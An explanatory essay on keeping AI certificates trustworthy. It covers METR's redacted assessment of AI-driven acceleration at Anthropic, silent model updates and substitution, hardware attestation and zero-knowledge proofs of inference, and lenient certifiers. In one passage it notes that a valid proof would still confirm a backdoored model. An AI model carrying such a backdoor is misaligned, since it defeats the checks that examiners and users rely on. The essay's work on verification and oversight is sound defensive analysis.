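METR spent the autumn of 2026 investigating whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can hardly answer these questions by testing public models, because a company may use its newest models internally for months before releasing them, or may never release them.

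METR's investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. METR's own list of the internal data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

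METR worked from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. The records and interviews gave METR deeper access than most examiners get, but it had to rely on Anthropic's records of how the unreleased models performed.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main measurement was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute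 as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

According to Mowshowitz, including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made the acceleration harder to explain as a single jump. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work. METR reasonably treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and still wait weeks for the training run.

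METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

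The public sentence was defensible as a statement of the central estimate, but "less than two" could mean 1.2, and readers could not tell that it meant almost two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

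METR had disagreed with the company before. METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was too small and coarse to show much about the overall risk.

The public cannot check most of the November findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

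Anthropic's reason is serious, particularly for anyone who worries about AI developing too fast. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR in the same way that users have to trust a provider. METR itself noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It did protect them somewhat by negotiating the freedom to publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can at least tell which conclusions rest on hidden evidence. A certificate without such a list gives readers less basis for judging its conclusions.

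### Secure rooms and sealed computers

Several methods let examiners use sensitive material without taking it away. Casper and colleagues describe what they call "de facto white-box" access, in which the examiner can run any calculation on the model but cannot copy its weights. This permits every white-box technique on their list. It gives much less protection to secrets in documents, because an examiner can remember them.

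For documents and data, the usual solution is a secure room. The examiner of the bank's software might read the borrowers' records on an offline computer at the provider's premises and leave with only a table of totals. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean rooms", along with "clean teams" who see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. In a large examination, the material can also be divided so that no single examiner sees all of it.

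When an examiner works in a room that belongs to the provider, the provider may be able to watch which tests the examiner runs and prepare for them next time. Privacy-preserving computation is meant to protect both the examiner and the provider. One version uses a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer's hardware whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read.

To test the mole app this way, the provider and the laboratory would first agree on a program that runs the model on the test photographs and counts the errors. The enclave would confirm cryptographically that it was running exactly that program. The provider would then send in its encrypted model, and the laboratory would send in its encrypted photographs. The enclave would output only the error count, keeping the model's weights hidden from the laboratory and the photographs hidden from the provider.

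This could also make strict testing cheaper. If the photographs stay secret, the laboratory could test several apps on the same set instead of collecting a new one each time. However, every published result reveals a little about what the set contains.

OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, has tried the approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips. Brundage and colleagues report that the trial protected each side's material from the other during evaluations, but tested only small systems that were not in commercial use. This is a promising start, but it does not show how well the method would work on a large commercial model.

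Sealing the computer also limits what the examiner can learn. If the program reports only that there were twelve errors, the laboratory cannot look at the twelve photographs and notice that they all show dark skin. The two sides could agree on a program that breaks down the errors by skin tone, but only if somebody thinks of it beforehand. The enclave can confirm which program it ran, but the laboratory needs separate proof that the model inside is the one on patients' phones.

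## Keeping a certificate true after the system changes

A certificate describes an application as it was when the examiner tested it, so it can be false a year later. The provider may have updated the application, the cases it handles may have changed, or users may be getting a different model from the one the examiner tested.

### Updates under an unchanged name

A statistical test covers only the exact weights the examiner tested. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore hold that any change to a certified model invalidates the guarantees from its performance tests. This applies even if the new version is better on average. In a small manual comparison of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and that Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data. If the bank's software expects a bare number from a language model,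 a more capable version that wraps the number in extra data could still break the software.

Users may not notice an update, because the model's name often stays the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Behaviour can change a lot under one name. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed (cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026).

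Many providers also offer dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that one of these, a dated version of GPT-4o, may have changed. When the model was used to evaluate AI agents, a "coupling" index averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but nobody has confirmed one, and a fault in the experiment could also produce exact zeros in every run.

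Small differences are even harder to interpret, because language models often answer the same question differently when asked again. In a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, also cited in *A Calibrated Instrument*, the same version gave different answers to the same question 2.8% or 7% of the time. An examiner who finds that 5% of the answers have changed may therefore be seeing only this variation.

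### When the cases change

A certificate can also stop being true when nobody has changed the model. Epic's sepsis model is an older but well-measured example. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts rose by 43% when the pandemic arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the increase was surely justified, because the remaining patients were sicker. But the University of Michigan's hospital considered enough of the alerts spurious to switch the model off in April 2020.

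*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answers for the same inputs change. Data drift occurs if the bank starts to attract younger applicants, while concept drift occurs if a recession makes the same kind of applicant less likely to repay.

Data drift is easier to monitor because the bank can see its applicants immediately, whereas it may wait years to learn who repaid. There is also a limit to the harm it can do. Suppose 1% of the mole app's photographs now come from a new phone that the test did not cover. At worst, the app gets all of them wrong, which raises the overall error rate by about one percentage point. Schweighofer and colleagues give the general rule

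|err(*p*) − err(*q*)| ≤ *d*(*p*, *q*)

where *p* is the old mix of cases, *q* is the new one, err is the error rate on each, and *d* is the share of cases that would have to be replaced to turn one mix into the other.

This is reassuring for a system that may make errors in 10% of cases, but not for a promise of one harmful answer in 10,000, because a shift of 1% could multiply that rate by about a hundred. Monitoring the inputs can therefore warn the provider that something has changed, but somebody then has to check the app on recent photographs with known diagnoses. The rule also assumes that the right answer to each case stays the same, so it does not hold for the bank in a recession.

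### When users get a different model

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues describe how a company that offers a model over the internet might substitute another, such as a smaller model or a "quantized" copy, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save computing power. In *Model Equality Testing* (2025), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. The outputs of 11 services differed detectably from those of the published weights.

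Some of these differences may have honest causes. *CertClaim* (2026) argues that this test compares a service with the model in a single reference configuration, so an honest provider's change of settings can look like a substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for such settings. It measures how probable each answer would be under the claimed model, adjusts for how random the whole batch is, and counts the answers that still look odd. An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in charges and takes a few minutes of computing. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model to score the answers, and outsiders have one only if the model's weights are published. A certifier with access to a secret model could use the same method.

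Providers also have good reasons to send some requests to a different model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic screened the prompts sent to Claude Fable 5 and either refused the flagged ones or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This was a safety measure, but test results for Fable 5 would not describe the answers from Opus 4.8.

Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers in their sample offered a way to confirm that the model on sale is the one in the published safety evaluation. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for instance, names "gpt-5-thinking" but not the dated version that produced the results. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version, but customers still have to take its word that this version is answering them. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, which may deter outsiders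 from checking.

### Expiry dates and surveillance audits

The oldest safeguard is an expiry date. Under Article 44 of the EU's AI Act, a certificate from a notified body (a certifier designated by an EU state) lasts at most five years for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The limit is four years for the other high-risk uses listed in the Act. The provider can renew it after a reassessment. A product that changes monthly could go through 60 versions in five years, or 48 in four, so an expiry date alone does very little to keep its certificate true.

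Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 usually last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. This schedule suits a certificate about an organisation, because an auditor reviewing a year with twelve updates can pick a few and check whether the company followed its own procedure. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires new tests every quarter, which is closer to the pace at which the product changes.

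The AI Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a notified body certified the system, the provider must tell that body about planned changes that could have either effect, and the body decides whether they need a full assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

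This rule depends heavily on the provider's judgment, since the notified body may never hear of a change that the provider considers harmless. Abraham and Bucknall want measurable triggers instead. A large enough change in abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, while a smaller shift in the answers to a fixed set of prompts would require new documentation. Providers would also have to disclose, within a set period, any change to components such as filters, hidden instructions or the routing of requests. Abraham and Bucknall admit that providers could learn to keep the answers to the fixed prompts stable while everything else changed.

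Some providers will not know they have a change to report. If the bank's software calls another company's language model under a name like "deepseek-chat", that company can change the software's behaviour without the bank's provider changing any code.

### Plans agreed in advance

acatech's *Certification of AI Systems* (2020) reports that in April 2020 Stefan Wrobel, the head of Fraunhofer IAIS, asked how a certified system could keep learning and suggested "structured updates" as a possible answer. The US medical regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has since developed the idea furthest. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve future changes, and the agency published its final guidance for AI devices two years later.

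The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that follows it without submitting a new application.

For the mole app, a plan might allow the manufacturer to release versions retrained on pictures from new phones, provided that each version passes a stated test on new cases. It would not allow the manufacturer to extend the app to rashes, because that would be a new use.

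The AI Act has a similar but much shorter rule. When a system continues to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them.

| Rule | Effect on a product with monthly updates |
|---|---|
| AI Act, expiry after four or five years | Up to 48 or 60 versions under one certificate |
| AI Act, new assessment after a substantial modification | Works if changes are rarely substantial; otherwise up to twelve assessments a year |
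| ISO/IEC 42001, yearly surveillance | Auditors can check how the company handles updates, but do not test each version |
| FDA, plan agreed in advance | Updates within the plan need no new application; anything else does |

The FDA's approach fits monthly updates best, but it is fast because the manufacturer tests each new version. The regulator approves the method in advance and does not see the result before release. A certifier could use the same approach but run the tests itself, which would be slower and more expensive.

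### Testing every new version

Each bad version has up to a 5% chance of passing, so repeated testing, like unlimited retakes, makes it more likely that a bad version will eventually pass. Schweighofer and colleagues propose two procedures from medical statistics to prevent this.

In fixed sequence testing, the examiner tests versions in the order of their release, each at the full 5%, and stops approving new ones after the first failure. This keeps the overall risk of approving a bad version at 5%, because no bad version can be approved unless the first bad one passes. But the mole app would need about 30,000 new photographs for each monthly update, or 360,000 a year. Even if its true error rate were one in a million, a hundred times better than promised, it would have a 30% chance of making at least one error in the year's twelve tests, which would end the sequence.

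The fallback procedure divides the 5% among the planned updates, so a version can still be approved after an earlier one fails. With twelve equal shares, the first version has to pass at 0.42%, which takes about 55,000 error-free photographs. When a version passes, its allowance is added to the next version's, which makes the next test easier. After a failure, the next version has only its own 0.42%.

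So for promises about rare errors, monthly retraining is hardly compatible with strict certification. A provider could reasonably retrain the model once a year and limit monthly updates to changes whose effect the examiner can work out without new photographs. For example, if the mole app lowers the threshold at which it advises seeing a doctor, it cannot wrongly reassure more people than before, but raising the threshold would require a new test.

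### Fingerprints and attestation

None of these procedures proves which model a user is getting. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can help. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight in the model's file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The examiner can print the tested model's hash on the certificate, preferably with the hashes of the surrounding software and settings.

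If the model runs on the user's own computer, this is almost enough. The factory can calculate the fingerprint of its dent detector and compare it with the one on the certificate. If the mole app's model runs on the phone, a laboratory that examined the app can download it like any patient and make the same comparison.

Keeping a certificate true is harder when the model runs on somebody else's computer. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a hash of its contents, which Abraham and Bucknall rate as the strongest link between identifier and model in their sample. But customers still have to trust that Replicate ran the file with that hash.

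With hardware attestation, users trust the chip's maker instead of the host. The model runs in a secure enclave like those examiners can use for confidential tests. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and model loaded into the enclave and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. The user's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the certificate. A full scheme must also link each answer to that enclave, so that the host cannot show a valid signature and then send an answer from somewhere else.

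The slowdown is small enough for everyday use. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on Nvidia's H100 chip. Protection reduced the number of requests processed by 2.9% when 64 ran at once and by 15.4% when there was only one. Song objects that users must trust the manufacturer's keys and software, and that an attacker may be able to extract secrets from the chip. This kind of attestation also does not extend to some other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs.

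### Proving which model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof does not require trust in any chip. A zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a statement is true, can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. It works roughly like this:

1. The provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary computer arithmetic can round differently from one chip to the next.
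2. It publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to the weights but keeps them secret.
3. For a given request, it computes the answer together with a proof that each step followed correctly from the committed weights.
4. The user's software checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the answer.

The check can be much quicker than the original calculation because it uses random tests that a false result is very unlikely to pass. Suppose a model multiplies two tables, *A* and *B*, each with 5,000 rows and columns, and the provider claims that the product is *C*. Redoing this in the usual way takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers. The user can instead pick a random list *r* of 5,000 numbers and check whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes only 75 million. If each random number comes from a range of two billion, a wrong *C* passes at most one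 time in two billion. The proof systems for language models use more elaborate checks of this kind, which also work when the user cannot see the tables.

Producing the proof is the expensive part. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a much larger model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a competing system and compares the two:

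| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one graphics chip | About 111 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Longest text in the tests | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | About 140 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
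| Coverage | By default, one token per proof | The whole answer, including random choices and where it stops |

According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times the computing time that an efficient server needs to read the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model without a proof, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Because Sable does not hide the weights, Solberg recommends it only for models whose weights are public.

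The conversion to whole numbers also changes the model slightly. On one set of texts, Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The differences seem to matter less in practice, since two other converted models scored within two percentage points of their originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But a certificate for the original would not automatically apply to the converted version, so the certifier would have to examine the version that the provider can prove.

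A provider that had to prove every answer would need dozens of times as much computing power, but a certifier needs far fewer proofs. If the wrong model produces at least 1% of the answers, a random sample of 300 has at least a 95% chance of including one of them. At Sable's price, 300 proofs of 4,096 tokens cost about $19. The sample must come from answers that customers received, because otherwise the provider could use the certified model only when answering the certifier.

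Another way to save money is to prove only parts of each calculation. Lim and Yong (2026) did this for a model with 70 billion parameters in *Seal, Then Sample*. According to Song, their system samples three of the model's internal blocks at random, so it would have only a 27% chance of catching a provider that falsified a tenth of the blocks. Lim and Yong do not claim that such sparse proofs authenticate a whole calculation.

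Song's own system checks samples of the ordinary calculation, so the provider does not have to convert the model. At the default settings, it reliably catches only providers that falsify at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens. This would catch a provider that uses a cheaper model throughout, but could miss one that falsifies a smaller share.

### What a valid proof leaves open

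All these methods establish which model ran, but not whether it is any good. If the certified model contains a backdoor, the proof will correctly confirm that the backdoored model produced the answer. If the examiner tested the model on the wrong photographs, every copy will have the same untested weaknesses.

A proof also covers only the calculation that the provider built into it. The mole app's model could correctly estimate a 4% chance of cancer, with a valid proof, while altered software around the model told the patient not to worry. FlashProve does not detect when a provider cuts an answer short, because the shortened answer passes as a complete one. A proof about a model cannot show that the information the model received from a website or database was true.

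Proofs do not help against drift, in which the model stays the same while the conditions it is used in change. In April 2020, a proof that Epic's sepsis model was unchanged would have been valid, but the hospital in Michigan would still have had good reason to switch it off.

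## When certifiers are lenient, and who supervises them

A fingerprint can prove that a user has the model the certifier approved, but the approval means little if the certifier approves almost everything. Certifiers have a reason to be lenient because the company they examine usually chooses and pays them. If one certifier would demand 30,000 new photographs and another would accept the mole app provider's own test report, the provider has a strong incentive to hire the second.

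A certifier can be lenient without being corrupt. An examiner who wants to keep a client can accept a weak justification or skip an awkward test without writing anything false.

### What leniency does to a certificate

Suppose 30% of the applications that reach a certifier meet the standard, and the certifier passes 95% of those. The meaning of its certificate then depends on how many of the bad ones also pass. Let *s* be the share of sound applications, *g* the pass rate among sound ones and *b* the pass rate among bad ones. The probability that a certified application is sound is

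*sg* / (*sg* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

If 5% of the bad applications pass, the share of certified applications that are sound is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035), or 89%. If 20% pass, it is 67%. The certificate looks the same in both cases, but the share of certified applications that are unsound triples, from 11% to 33%.

A lenient certifier may also attract weaker applicants, which makes matters worse:

| Share of bad applications that pass | Certified ones that are sound, if 30% of applicants are | Certified ones that are sound, if 10% of applicants are |
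|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 68% |
| 20% | 67% | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 17% |
| 95% | 30% | 10% |

In the last row, good and bad applications pass equally often, so the certificate contains no information at all.

Lenient certifiers earn more in the short run. Of 100 applicants in the 30% column, the certifier that passes 5% of the bad ones issues 32 certificates, and the one that passes 20% issues about 43. If each certificate brings in a yearly fee, the lenient certifier earns a third more. Users see neither *b* nor *s*, so they may take years to notice the difference.

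### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment by the client distorts examinations, and whether this can be fixed, comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with Gujarat's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured their emissions. Audit teams needed new approval every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken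 all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
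4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Toward the end of the study, the researchers had the engineers repeat measurements at plants that had kept the old system, without warning the auditors. The results reported under the old system were largely fictitious. For soot and other particles, auditors reported that 7% of these plants were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

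Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reform cut this by about 80%, but some false reporting continued. In reformed audits, 39% of particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with only 14% of the engineers' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where they had been assigned and paid independently, so better auditors do not explain the difference. Older psychological research, which Duflo and colleagues cite, had suggested that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, but in Gujarat changing the incentives was enough to overcome most of the bias.

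The plants also responded, cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between readings). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

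The experiment made all four changes together, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not re-checked can take the money and behave as before. One who is re-checked but still relies on the plant for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. For AI, I expect the re-checks to transfer better to some parts of an examination than to others.

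A second laboratory can repeat an error-rate test of the mole app even more exactly than an engineer can repeat a smokestack reading, because it can test the same version of the app. But no one can check by measurement the judgment that a lending model's transparency justifies its extra refusals.

Most AI certification is voluntary, so it also lacks the threat of penalties. Avin, Belfield and colleagues argue in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) that auditing can contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences.

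### Privacy seals on websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems signed up for mailing lists and installed downloads to see what happened. Sites were rated untrustworthy if, for example, they sent floods of junk mail or bundled spyware with their programs. Of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

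Untrustworthy sites must have been more likely than trustworthy ones to apply for TRUSTe's seal. Edelman's figures imply that 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites held it, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy ones. If both groups had applied equally often, a certifier that passed every applicant would have certified them at the same rate. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to stop them. It relied heavily on applicants' descriptions of their own practices and revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

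TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. The rejection rate is a weak defence. If only 30% of applicants had been sound, a certifier that turned away 12% would have passed at least 83% of the bad ones. The required changes are a stronger defence, because Edelman compared certified sites with other sites, not with their own earlier behaviour. Certification may have improved some sites that remained worse than average.

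SiteAdvisor also tested for things TRUSTe had never promised. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send or what its software could do, so a site could follow every rule and still fail Edelman's test. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, defends the comparison by arguing that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good practice. Users could easily make the same mistake with an AI certificate that covers only a company's management system.

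BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites (1%) were untrustworthy. That rate was lower than the rate for uncertified sites, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it reversed when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The evidence that strictness helped is therefore much weaker than the evidence against TRUSTe. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates and eventually closed the programme to new ones.

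Edelman suggests that concern for reputation does little to keep a certifier honest when users learn slowly, because it can keep selling its seal until they learn to ignore it. TRUSTe began with well-known companies and could rely on their good reputations for years. Edelman estimates that the share of its member sites that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006.

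### The breast implants made with industrial silicone

Medical devices had a much stricter regime than websites, and the law required assessments by notified bodies. The regime still failed to catch the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had audited PIP's quality system. French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010.

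Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received the implants in 2008, had them removed. The manufacturer, PIP, had become insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had checked the delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that PIP was not using an approved silicone.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that, under the directive then in force, a certifier (a "notified body") had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Those obligations included making sure that the manufacturer followed the approved quality system and deciding whether the certificate could remain valid.

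This rule leaves a gap, because a certifier that does not look for evidence is less likely to find any, and a manufacturer that deceives its certifier will try to hide the evidence. The EU has since replaced the directive with a regulation that requires unannounced audits.

An AI provider could cheat in a similar way by selling a different model from the one it showed the examiner. Comparing the two models' fingerprints is the closest equivalent to checking PIP's invoices.

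### Recent cases

The American start-up Delve promised to use AI agents to get companies through security audits in days instead of weeks or months, and said in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. An anonymous whistleblower then accused it of fabricating evidence for two common kinds of security audit, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and of steering customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the results. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve denied this. It said it supplied standard templates, not ready-made evidence, and that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator has dropped the company.

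These accusations are unproven. They matter for AI because auditors certify an organisation's management of information security under ISO 27001 in much the same way as they certify its management of AI under ISO/IEC 42001. If an auditor relies on software-generated evidence, somebody still has to check that it describes what the company does.

On 4 August 2025, Greece's national accreditation council suspended for six months the accreditation of IRIS, one of the country's largest certifiers of organic products. Pagenews.gr (2025) reports that complaints about rapid mass certification had led to an emergency audit, which found major breaches of the rules.

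### Supervising the certifiers

The usual answer to lenient certifiers is accreditation. Assessors from the accreditation body inspect the certifier's files, check the qualifications of its staff and watch some of its audits. They work from different standards depending on what the certifier certifies:

| Standard | Applies to certifiers of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Products, processes and services | A certificate for the mole app itself |
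| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Management systems of any kind | A certificate for a factory's quality management |
| ISO/IEC 42006, in addition to 17021-1 | AI management systems | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the mole app's provider |

ISO/IEC 17065 and 17021-1 both require certifiers to manage conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise a company on the product or system it certifies, and the people who examine that product or system may not decide whether to issue the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, including what auditors need to know about AI. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows this payment, although it lists it as a potential threat to impartiality.

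Accreditation is already in use for AI management systems. The American accreditation body ANAB was taking applications from certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 by February 2024, when the large certifier DNV applied. DNV withdrew nine months later. Accreditation is less advanced for certificates that cover individual AI applications, such as TÜV Austria's.

Accreditation bodies impose penalties. Between April and June 2026, the British accreditation body fully suspended 19 organisations and withdrew accreditation from three, according to UKAS's *Sanctions*. Only two of the suspended organisations were certification bodies, and most of the others were medical laboratories. None of the three that lost accreditation was a certification body. Such numbers are hard to interpret, because few penalties could mean either that certifiers are good or that supervision is lenient.

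The known scandals suggest that routine supervision misses a lot. Complaints exposed the Greek certifier. In an earlier case in Dubai, two undercover reporters posing as directors of a non-existent electrical firm bought a quality-management certificate from an accredited certifier. Gulf News' *DAC withdraws accreditation, leaving fate of nearly 1,500 certificates hanging in balance* reports that the local accreditation body dropped the certifier within three months. As the headline suggests, harsh penalties also hit honest clients. With few AI certifiers to choose from, an accreditation body might well hesitate to close one down.

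*News Updates April 2026* (2026), from NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, describes agreements under the Global Accreditation Cooperation by which members accept certificates issued under each other's supervision. This spares exporters a second examination, but a German hospital may be relying on the strictness of an accreditation body it has never heard of.

### Liability, publication and random assignment

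A certifier that must pay for its mistakes has a reason to test more carefully. Suppose a proper test of the mole app costs €600,000, and skipping it creates a one-in-ten chance of certifying an app that will cause €10 million in harm. The expected harm is €1 million, so a certifier that is liable for all of it saves money by testing. If its contract excludes liability, skipping the test saves it €600,000, and patients bear the risk.

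Certifiers have often excluded liability. Edelman found that TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, though users could have no other use for them. He proposed that certifiers should be liable for negligence, at least for their worst errors.

In the PIP case, the EU court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left the conditions for liability to national law. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, written before the EU judgment, a French commercial court had held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, while the German courts that had decided such cases had not. A patient's chances of compensation for harm from a certified AI application may likewise depend on the country. Heavier liability may also lead certifiers to raise their fees, turn away unfamiliar applications or word their certificates so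 narrowly that they promise very little.

Publishing the full report lets outsiders judge how strict an examination was. METR's reviews of AI companies do this in part, despite redactions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants reports to state what the assessor examined and left out. He also criticises September's White House accord with AI companies for not defining who may assess them or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter entry rules would probably benefit it, but the objection is fair because a firm that helped design a safety control should not judge it.

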